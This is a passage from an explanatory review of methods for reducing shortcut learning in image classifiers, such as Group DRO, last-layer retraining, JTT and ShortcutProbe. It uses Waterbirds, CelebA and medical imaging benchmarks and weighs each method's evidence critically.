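Suppose the four groups start with weights of 0.25 each and have losses of 0.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.2. After one update for each group, using a large η of 1 to make the effect visible, the weights are 0.14, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.15. The hardest group now has about three times the influence of the easiest. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

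| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal group weights | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Group DRO needs strong regularisation to work this well. With ordinary settings and long training, the CelebA network fitted nearly every training image, so the loss was close to zero even in the worst group and Group DRO had little to correct. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with standard training. On Waterbirds, Group DRO still helped with these settings (76.9% against 60.0%), although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. Much stronger weight decay raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

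Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test, so the researchers added C / √n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training keeps prioritizing the small group after its training loss has fallen. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

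The labels don't have to be exact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for standard training with the same weight decay.

### Retraining the last layer

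Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a less demanding method, deep feature reweighting. Developers train a network in the standard way, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer to a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Only this set needs attribute labels. If the new layer performs well, the frozen layers must already have encoded the core feature, and the original last layer gave it too little weight.

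Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, applied the method to Waterbirds and to photographs of skin lesions. In the skin images, a coloured patch appears beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones, so the researchers inserted patches into malignant test images. They also measured how strongly the features still responded to the shortcut. For each unit feeding the last layer, they made a Grad-CAM map and calculated the share of its highlighted area that lay on the background or the patch:

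| Network and data | Worst group, before → after | Average share on the shortcut, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% → 82% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37% → 71% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 66% → 86% | 0.14 → 0.14 |
| Vision transformer, skin lesions | 16% → 76% | 0.23 → 0.26 |

The large gains support Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation, as does another experiment by Le and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 on images that included no birds on misleading backgrounds, and it still recognised 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. A network using only the background would have recognised almost none.

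However, all these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. The features may come more from that pretraining than from standard training on the skewed data. The retrained layer may also benefit from new examples, since the usual Waterbirds validation set has roughly 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. The method also cannot restore what a network has lost, and Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the deep layers of fine-tuned networks lose some of the core feature.

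The last column of the table suggests that retraining the last layer leaves the shortcut in the features. On the skin images, the ResNet-18's retrained layer did not use 80% of the units, but the rest responded to the patch about as much as before. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes the shares in that column imprecise. The conclusion does fit Park and colleagues' experiment, in which a last layer trained on skewed data turned frozen features into a texture classifier.

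### Making features independent of the attribute

Another approach removes the attribute from the features. Makar and colleagues add a penalty that compares the features φ(x) of images with different attribute values:

loss = weighted classification loss + λ · MMD(φ(x) when a = 0, φ(x) when a = 1)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights make the attribute and the label unrelated, as in the Waterbirds table above.

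Without these weights, the penalty could remove the core feature too. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, against 1.6% of the birds on land. A feature that identified every bird correctly would have very different distributions on the two backgrounds, so the penalty would discourage it. After weighting, both shares are 50% and this feature incurs no penalty. ComBat, the correction for hospital differences in microscope slides, can fail for the same reason.

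Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of separating target and attribute. Their encoder reduces each image to four numbers. Two of them, z₁, predict the target and the other two, z₂, predict the attribute. The loss is

loss = ½ · (target loss + attribute loss) + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation, which tests whether images that lie far apart in z₁ also tend to lie far apart in z₂, and is zero only if the two are independent. Another is mutual information, which a second network has to estimate during training. The researchers also tested an adversarial method, which trains a single set of features against a classifier for the attribute, much as Stojnić and colleagues trained their added layer against a probe.

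In one task the target was fluid around the lungs on CheXpert X-rays and the attribute was the patient's sex. In another, the target was drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans, and the attribute was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The link held for 95% of training images. In the reversed test, 95% of images had the combinations that were rare in training:

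| Method | AUC, X-rays, reversed | AUC, eye scans, reversed | Sex recovered from the target features | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Balanced groups | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation, balanced groups | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
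| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |

Müller and Berens conclude that balancing combined with distance correlation is the most consistent choice and works better than balancing alone. This holds for the features, which reveal much less about the patient's sex with the combined method (guessing would recover sex 50% of the time). For diagnosis, the combined method's advantage on X-rays was 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. Its advantage on the eye scans was larger, but the results of balancing alone varied widely there (a standard deviation of 0.09).

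Distance correlation did little on the X-rays without balancing, as expected from the argument about weights. When 95% of images follow the link, two accurate predictions cannot be independent. Mutual information still worked without balancing, which this argument does not explain.

The researchers also tried MMD as a measure of D, with poor results, and suggest that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula compares the distribution of z₁ with that of z₂. The difference is close to zero when z₁ and z₂ are identical copies, even though that is the strongest dependence possible. On the handwritten digits in the same benchmark, a classifier recovered the attribute from the target features 98% of the time after training with MMD and balanced groups. The result is therefore not evidence against Makar and colleagues' method, which compares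 images with different attribute values.

How much any of these methods helps depends on the strength of the link. On the digits, the methods gave no substantial gain until the link held for more than 85% of training images, and on the eye scans until about 90%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped when the link held for between 70% and 85% of training images.

### Borrowing features from another diagnosis

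Balancing groups is impossible when one of them is empty. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, using data from 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They selected training data in which every patient with heart failure had an attribute, such as being 63 or older, and no patient without heart failure did. In the test set of 111 patients, the attribute was unrelated to the diagnosis.

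Their solution reverses Kirichenko and colleagues' division of labour. The features come from a task without the skew, and only the last layer learns from the skewed data. They first trained a DenseNet-121 on two large public X-ray collections, then on pneumonia in their own patients, where they had arranged for the attribute to be uninformative. Finally they froze the features and fitted a new last layer for heart failure. The AUCs for heart failure were:

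| Training | Skewed by age | Sex | Body-mass index | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on the skewed data | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The same, after pretraining on X-rays | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Last layer only, after pretraining on X-rays | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last layer only, after X-rays and pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement came from pretraining on X-rays and freezing the features. The pneumonia step added between 0.01 and 0.06, which is small relative to the uncertainty in a test with 111 patients. The confidence interval for the 0.84 result, for instance, runs from 0.73 to 0.92.

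The method also leaves much of the shortcut in place. In the experiment where sex was the shortcut, the final model's heart-failure scores separated men from women with an AUC of 0.84, better than they separated patients with and without heart failure. Features learned for pneumonia evidently still encode sex, and a last layer fitted to perfectly skewed data will use it.

Jabbour and colleagues then replaced the patient attributes with a barely noticeable cue. They blurred every X-ray slightly, using one strength for patients with heart failure and another for the rest. The method matched training on data without the skew, with an AUC of 0.82, when the two strengths were hard for a network to tell apart, but reached only 0.69 when they were easy to tell apart. The benefit also shrank as the researchers linked blur to pneumonia, and with a strong link the method did little better than training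 all layers on the skewed data.

In practice, a hospital needs a related diagnosis that does not share the spurious correlation. It needs only the weights of a model trained on that diagnosis, not the original images. Heart failure and pneumonia are closely related because both involve fluid in the lungs, but not every disease has such a closely related diagnosis.

### Cropping, masking and blurring

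None of the methods so far depends on where the cue is or how many pixels it covers. Editing the image before training does, and the edit can also remove the core feature:

| Edit | Cues it can remove | Cost when the core feature is small or fine |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Corner tokens, text, borders | May cut off evidence near the edge |
| Masking the background | Scenery, objects outside an outline | The outline may exclude a lesion, or reveal the answer by its shape |
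| Blurring | Noise patterns, traces of compression | Erases fracture lines and textures of the same width |
| Downsampling | The same fine patterns | Also leaves fewer pixels on the lesion |

Cropping can help when the core feature is small, because the feature then fills more of the resized image. If a crop to the lungs keeps half the area of a 1,024-pixel X-ray, it is about 724 pixels wide. After the crop is shrunk to 256 pixels, the average nodule box is 26 pixels wide, compared with 19 without the crop. But cropping removes only cues that appear in a fixed place, and Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray.

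Masking follows the object more closely, so it would introduce a new shortcut if the software that draws the outline drew it differently for healthy and diseased patients. The glaucoma networks in Sourget and colleagues' study learned to classify images by the size of the visible area when it differed between the classes.

Blurring separates cue from evidence only if they differ in scale. A Gaussian blur of width σ keeps this fraction of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every p pixels:

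contrast kept = e^(−2π²σ² / p²)

A blur with σ = 2 leaves 0.7% of the contrast in a noise pattern that repeats every 4 pixels and 99% in one that repeats every 74 pixels. An average nodule in a full-size X-ray would survive, but fabric texture or a fine fracture line would disappear with the noise. Neither blurring nor downsampling removes a coarse cue such as overall brightness. Developers would instead need to remove the lowest frequencies, which helped Şirin and colleagues' networks on texture tasks.

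### Guiding attention instead of hiding pixels

The centre of the human retina, the fovea, sees fine detail, while the rest of the eye sees a coarser picture. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, borrow the idea for robots without reducing the image. The models they study turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network, trained on frames that people had annotated, predicts a mask with values near 1 for the robot and the objects the task involves and near 0 elsewhere. While the robot model learns a task, an additional loss pulls its attention towards the mask:

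loss = action loss + λ · ‖attention − mask‖²

Attention here means how much weight the model gives to each part of the image, and the researchers scale both attention and mask to add up to 1. The two losses often called for opposing changes to the weights. If g_mask and g_act are their gradients and g_mask · g_act is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

g_mask − (g_mask · g_act / ‖g_act‖²) · g_act

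With g_act = (1, 0) and g_mask = (−0.5, 1), this leaves (0, 1). The correction was necessary in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps. After training, the robot uses ordinary camera images without a mask.

Sun and colleagues tested four models on eight simulated tasks, adding three to five irrelevant objects to the table as distractions. The average success of one model, π0.5, rose from 41% to 71% with distractions and from 83% to 88% without them. On five tasks with a real robot arm, its average success rose from 27% to 53% with distractions and from 60% to 69% without them.

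The attention maps improved enormously, but the additional loss trains them directly, so success rates are better evidence here. It is less certain that shortcuts caused the original failures. The training scenes had no such distractions, so the robots may have failed because the objects were new. One of the real tasks is closer to a test of a shortcut. The robot had to put a folded garment in a cabinet whose right door had always been closed in training, and the researchers opened that door for the test. With the additional loss, success rose from 23% to 53%.

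A medical version would keep the fine detail that blurring destroys, but somebody would have to outline the evidence in many images. It would also have limited precision for small lesions, because the loss compares attention and mask on a coarse grid. If that grid had 16 by 16 cells, each cell would be 64 pixels wide on a 1,024-pixel-wide X-ray, slightly less than the width of an average nodule box, so a mark right beside the nodule could fall in the same cell.

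### When the attribute carries diagnostic information

All these corrections can discard useful information. On data like the Waterbirds training set, Group DRO misclassified 6.5% of images, compared with 3.0% for standard training. A hospital whose patients will always resemble the training data could reasonably prefer the uncorrected network.

Jabbour and colleagues accept this point. They note that older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia nearly everywhere, so learning that link can make a model better, and they direct their method at links that may not hold elsewhere. Makar and colleagues also focus on problems where ignoring the attribute need not reduce accuracy. With either approach, the developer must still decide which links are stable, which takes data from several hospitals or medical knowledge.

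The corrections also differ in how much they remove. Balancing breaks the link between attribute and diagnosis but lets the network use the attribute as context. A network might need to recognise breast tissue, for example, to avoid mistaking its shadow for fluid. An independence penalty discourages the network from encoding the attribute at all. In Müller and Berens's X-ray experiment, adding such a penalty, distance correlation, to balancing left the AUC on the original test set unchanged at 0.88. In one of Le and colleagues' experiments, however, pruning the parts of a network that encoded the coloured patch reduced accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to 49%, because those parts also helped to recognise the cancer.

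If an attribute such as age is useful only because it changes the probability of disease, a hospital can add that information back after the correction. A network trained on balanced groups treats disease as equally likely at every age, so its log-odds reflect only the evidence in the image. Adding the log-odds of disease in the patient's age group gives the full estimate. Suppose the network reports 80% (log-odds 1.39). In an age group where 20% have the disease (−1.39), the sum is 0, or 50%. In an age group where 5% have it (−2.94), the sum is −1.56, or about 17%.

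The calculation requires that the network's probabilities are accurate, the local disease rates are reliable, and images of patients with a given age and diagnosis look the same as they did in training. The hospital can then update the rates without retraining the network, and a doctor who takes the patient's age into account no longer counts it twice.

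## What works when the shortcut is unknown, or there are several?

Without attribute labels, a developer cannot tell from the training images alone which features are spurious. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a proof that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature is stable. Methods for unknown shortcuts therefore rely on an assumption, such as that networks learn shortcuts first, or on a person or a second model to identify the spurious features. Many also use attribute labels indirectly, to choose their settings.

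### Upweighting a first model's errors

Liu and colleagues' method Just Train Twice (JTT, 2021) assumes that a briefly trained network relies mostly on the shortcut, so that most of its errors are images that contradict the shortcut. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way for a small number of passes.
2. List the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the images, repeating the listed ones many times.

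In the Waterbirds training set, a first network that used only the background would misclassify 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Repeating each of these images 19 times would give 3,496 landbirds on water, compared with 3,498 on land, and 1,064 waterbirds on land, compared with 1,057 on water. The background would then carry almost no information about the type of bird, even though nobody had labelled the backgrounds.

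In practice, the first network's errors depend on how long it trains. If it trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the list is empty. If it trains too briefly, the list also includes many ordinary images. Developers usually choose the number of training passes, and how many times to repeat the listed images, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires attribute labels for that set.

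Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, tested JTT without those labels. They chose settings by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels. They also tested last-layer retraining with class labels in place of group labels, and a method of their own. Every method except standard training could use half of the validation set for training. Worst-group accuracy was:

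| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 40.6% | 60.4% |
| Last-layer retraining, class labels | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

JTT helped on Waterbirds but did worse than standard training on CelebA. Group labels do not guarantee a large gain on CelebA either. When Alavi ran JTT with them, its worst-group accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 44.8% for standard training.

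### Finding shortcuts in the features

ShortcutProbe looks for features that lead a network to give the same answer for images of different classes. If the network calls both a gull and a sparrow on a lake "waterbird", whatever the two images share may be a shortcut. The method freezes the network up to its last layer and searches the features v of held-out images for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix A. It keeps only the part of v that lies along those directions:

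s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ v

Suppose a network has two features, one for water and one for webbed feet, and the sparrow's values are 3 and 0.5. If A contains only the water direction, s is (3, 0). The method adjusts A until the last layer gives the same answer from s as it gave from the whole image, for correctly and incorrectly classified images alike. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

loss from the full features / loss from s

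The ratio is small when the layer classifies well from the full features and badly from the suspected shortcut.

The choice of held-out images may supply some of the information that group labels would have given. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so a method that retrains on it benefits from that balance even without using background labels. This may be why last-layer retraining with class labels did almost as well as ShortcutProbe on Waterbirds. When Zheng and colleagues took the images from the training set instead, ShortcutProbe hardly improved on standard training. They attribute this to the network having already fitted most of the training images, which is also plausible.

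CelebA provides better evidence for the method, because its validation photographs are about as unbalanced as its training photographs. ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by almost 38 points, and Alavi found a similar gain. The method did not help in Alavi's tests on two versions of Spawrious, another benchmark with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy stayed at 55.1% on one version and fell from 34.1% to 32.7% on the other.

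The CheXpert result is harder to attribute to shortcut removal. Its groups combine race and sex with whether the X-ray shows any finding. Worst-group accuracy rose, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. Retraining with class labels achieved most of the worst-group gain, so much of the improvement may come from treating the two diagnoses more equally. Zheng and colleagues found that replacing the learned directions with random ones still helped, though less, so the gain does not depend entirely on finding the right shortcut.

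### Counterexamples and who checks them

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, create the images that the training set lacks:

1. An image generator edits a training image until the network changes its answer.
2. A teacher, either a person or a second model, compares the two images and decides whether the evidence for the class has really changed.
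3. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The network trains again, and the cycle repeats.

For example, the generator might edit a photograph of a blond woman so that the network classifies it as "not blond". If the edit makes her look male but leaves her hair unchanged, the teacher keeps the label "blond". The edited image joins the training set with that label, and the developer learns that the network was using signs of a person's sex. Bender and colleagues choose the final model by the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, so this step needs no group labels.

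They tested the method on 1,000 training images per dataset with a strong planted or natural correlation, and on a set of 1,507 microscope images of follicles in rat ovaries. The task there is to tell early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually larger. A rule based on size alone would be right 82% of the time. The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, which can be high even if one group does badly:

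| Dataset | Standard training | Last-layer retraining with group labels | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Lymph-node cancer (Camelyon17) | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

Bender and colleagues emphasise that their method, unlike its competitors, had no group labels. But in most of the experiments the teacher was a network trained on additional data without the correlation. That is more help than group labels provide, and a developer who had such a network could use it instead. They tested a human teacher only on artificial images of grey squares, where the method improved the network. When the teacher answered at random, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgements and not merely from the extra images.

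The method also depends heavily on the image generator. On the lymph-node images, three other generators, including FastDiME, left the average at 55.3% or lower. Unlike reweighting, a good generator can fill a group that has no images.

Alavi automated both the search and the checking. His system uses a vision-language model to describe the images a network gets wrong and those it gets right with confidence. It proposes edits based on the differences, tests which ones change the network's output, and retrains the network on edited images. When the system chose from exact edits, such as replacing the background behind a cut-out bird, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.5%. With generated edits, it was 80.0%, compared with 74.1% for standard training, and on CelebA generated edits did slightly worse than standard training. Many accepted edits had failed to change the shortcut. Only 14%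 to 43% of those meant to change the background did so.

A checker that accepts harmful edits can do more damage. Alavi replaced the bird in 5% of the training images with one of the other class but kept the original labels. With a second shortcut still present, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. People and language models would probably miss such errors more often when the label depends on a hairline fracture than when it depends on a bird, and they could not see whether an edit had altered a scanner's noise pattern.

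### Choosing among many recorded attributes

Hospitals often have the opposite problem to missing labels, because their records contain dozens of attributes and nobody knows which ones matter. Correcting for all of them quickly becomes impossible. With k attributes that each have two values, there are 2^k combinations, and a two-class target doubles the number of groups. For k = 10,

combinations of attributes: 2¹⁰ = 1,024

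groups: 2 · 1,024 = 2,048

images per group, if equally common: 10,000 / 2,048 ≈ 4.9

Spurious correlations make the distribution far less even. Suppose each attribute independently matches the label in 95% of the 10,000 images. All ten attributes then match in about 5,987 images (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%). A given attribute is the only one that fails to match in about 315 images, and a given pair in about 17. The 968 combinations in which three or more attributes fail to match have only about 115 images between them, so at least 853 of these combinations are empty and the dataset can't be balanced across all combinations.

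If only two of the ten attributes matter, there are eight groups. About 25 images contradict both shortcuts, which is few but enough to use. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, propose two tests for selecting the relevant attributes:

- Is the attribute still related to the target once the other attributes are known?
- Does the image contain information about the attribute beyond what the target and the other attributes reveal?

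They illustrate this with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Camera quality affects the photograph directly, so it can pass both tests if it is also related to the diagnosis. A high-sugar diet may help cause the disease but probably does not change the retina's appearance in any other way, so it should fail the second test, in which case a correction can ignore it.

The second test is difficult to apply to high-resolution images because statistical tests of independence lose power as the number of variables grows. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 values, and a 1,024 by 1,024 image contains about 3.1 million. Zheng and Makar first train a network to predict all the attributes from the image, then apply the test to its predictions. With 12 two-valued attributes, the test involves only about a dozen values at any resolution, but the method works only if the network can detect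 the attributes.

To test the method, they made a version of Waterbirds with two real shortcuts, the background and small black patches, and ten attributes that were related to the type of bird but did not affect the image. The tests identified both shortcuts in all ten simulations when they used the network's predictions, but in only one when they used the raw pixels. In the other nine, they missed one of the two. This is good evidence that image size can make a list of suspected shortcuts harder to test, and that summarising the image first can solve the problem.

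Zheng and Makar then reweight the data and penalise features that depend on the selected attributes. On the retina photographs, with a single planted shortcut, their method had an AUC of 0.72 when they reversed the correlation, compared with 0.69 for standard training. They describe this as a vast improvement, but the standard error of the 0.72 was 0.026. The selection step is more convincing, but it requires labels for every candidate attribute and cannot find a shortcut that nobody has recorded.

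### Suppressing one cue and exposing another

Most benchmarks, including the original Waterbirds, have one planted shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when there are several. They noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. To test whether networks use the watermark, they added a similar transparent one to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W.

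When a watermark of Chinese characters was added to the images, a standard ResNet-50 became 40 points better at recognising cartons, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The rise for cartons is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" across all images rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the drop probably came from the watermark disturbing the images in other ways. Li and colleagues also chose the text that lowered accuracy most, and another line of Chinese characters lowered it by about 6 points instead of 27. CLIP models, whose web training data also contain cartons with watermarks, became 12 to 16 points better at recognising cartons.

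For a more controlled test, they built UrbanCars. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background and a second object to the right. The network has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. In the training set, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car 95% of the time. The two are independent for a given type of car, so only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%) have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object. The validation and test sets have no such correlations.

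The table shows how many points lower accuracy was when the cues misled the network than on a mixture like the training data:

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
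| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Correcting for one cue made the network more vulnerable to the other. JTT had the same problem because the first network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass, its answers on the balanced validation images agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the second object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The errors on JTT's list therefore came mainly from relying on the background after one pass, and increasingly from relying on the second object after two. JTT failed to remove both shortcuts even though Li and colleagues used labels for both to choose when to stop training.

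They conclude that suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on others. Alavi's analysis shows that accuracy can fall in the same way even if reliance on the other shortcut stays the same. His simplified model weighs cues by their log-odds, like the two-cue rule described earlier. Suppose the car's shape is right 90% of the time (log-odds 2.20) and each shortcut 95% (2.94). When the shape is clear, the total for the correct class is:

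| | Both shortcuts in use | Object no longer in use |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 |
| Both mislead | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.69 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 |

In the first row, the object offset the misleading background before the correction. Without that offset, the network gets those images wrong, although it gives the background the same weight as before. The second row improves, which matches the last column of the UrbanCars results. In this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower the accuracy of particular groups.

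Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with two misleading cues, the background and a watermark. Removing reliance on the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing reliance on both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Alavi is the paper's only author and used AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

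The ImageNet results are weaker evidence for the effect than the UrbanCars results. When Li and colleagues trained a last layer on images with altered textures, the watermark's effect on carton accuracy rose from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so that six-point increase corresponds to three images.

One solution is to train several last layers on the same features. Each layer learns from images in which software has altered one cue. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image contains and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by only 5.9 points when both cues pointed to the wrong class. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for individual images, but its users must know which shortcuts exist and how to alter them.

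An audit can also miss shortcuts when a network relies on several at once. Alavi trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs with eight planted cues. Changing one cue seldom changed the network's answer, because the other seven still favored the original answer. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the network's score found all eight.

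### Why the camera traces behaved differently

Training an added layer to ignore JPEG settings also made image encoders less sensitive to the camera, and Stojnić and colleagues report the same for other processing and camera attributes. This seems to contradict the Whac-A-Mole results. In Alavi's networks, however, removing reliance on four of the eight cues in the cat and dog photographs lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points on images where only the other four cues were misleading, and accuracy did not improve for any group of those images.

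One possible explanation is that an encoder detects compression, resizing and camera traces with many of the same features, so suppressing those features reduces sensitivity to all of them. A network probably recognises a forest road and a cow with largely different features, so suppressing the features for one has little effect on how it recognises the other.

The training objectives also differ. The UrbanCars networks were still trained to predict the type of car, and the remaining shortcut helped them do so. The layer that Stojnić and colleagues added was not trained to classify anything, so its training did not push it to rely more on another trace. An experiment that separately correlated compression and camera type with the class, then corrected a classifier for only one of them, would help distinguish the two explanations.

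*MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing multiple shortcuts in transformers, hypothesizes that a weak shortcut may reduce reliance on a strong one. The paper describes the effect of such interactions as unknown.

### Carrying a correction to a new hospital

Benchmarks usually test a corrected network on the shortcuts that the researchers planted or labelled. Steinmann and colleagues point out that passing such a test does not show that the network uses relevant features, since it may have switched to a shortcut that nobody has identified. Testing the network on images from a new hospital can reveal whether it has, because many attributes change at once.

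Yang and colleagues (2024) found that corrections which made chest X-ray models fairer between patient groups at the training hospital often did not work at new hospitals. Unlabelled shortcuts could be one reason, although patients and labelling habits also differ between hospitals. For example, a network corrected for patients' sex can still rely on which scanner took the image, and the link between scanner and disease may differ at the next hospital. The model that is fairest on one hospital's data may therefore not be the fairest elsewhere.
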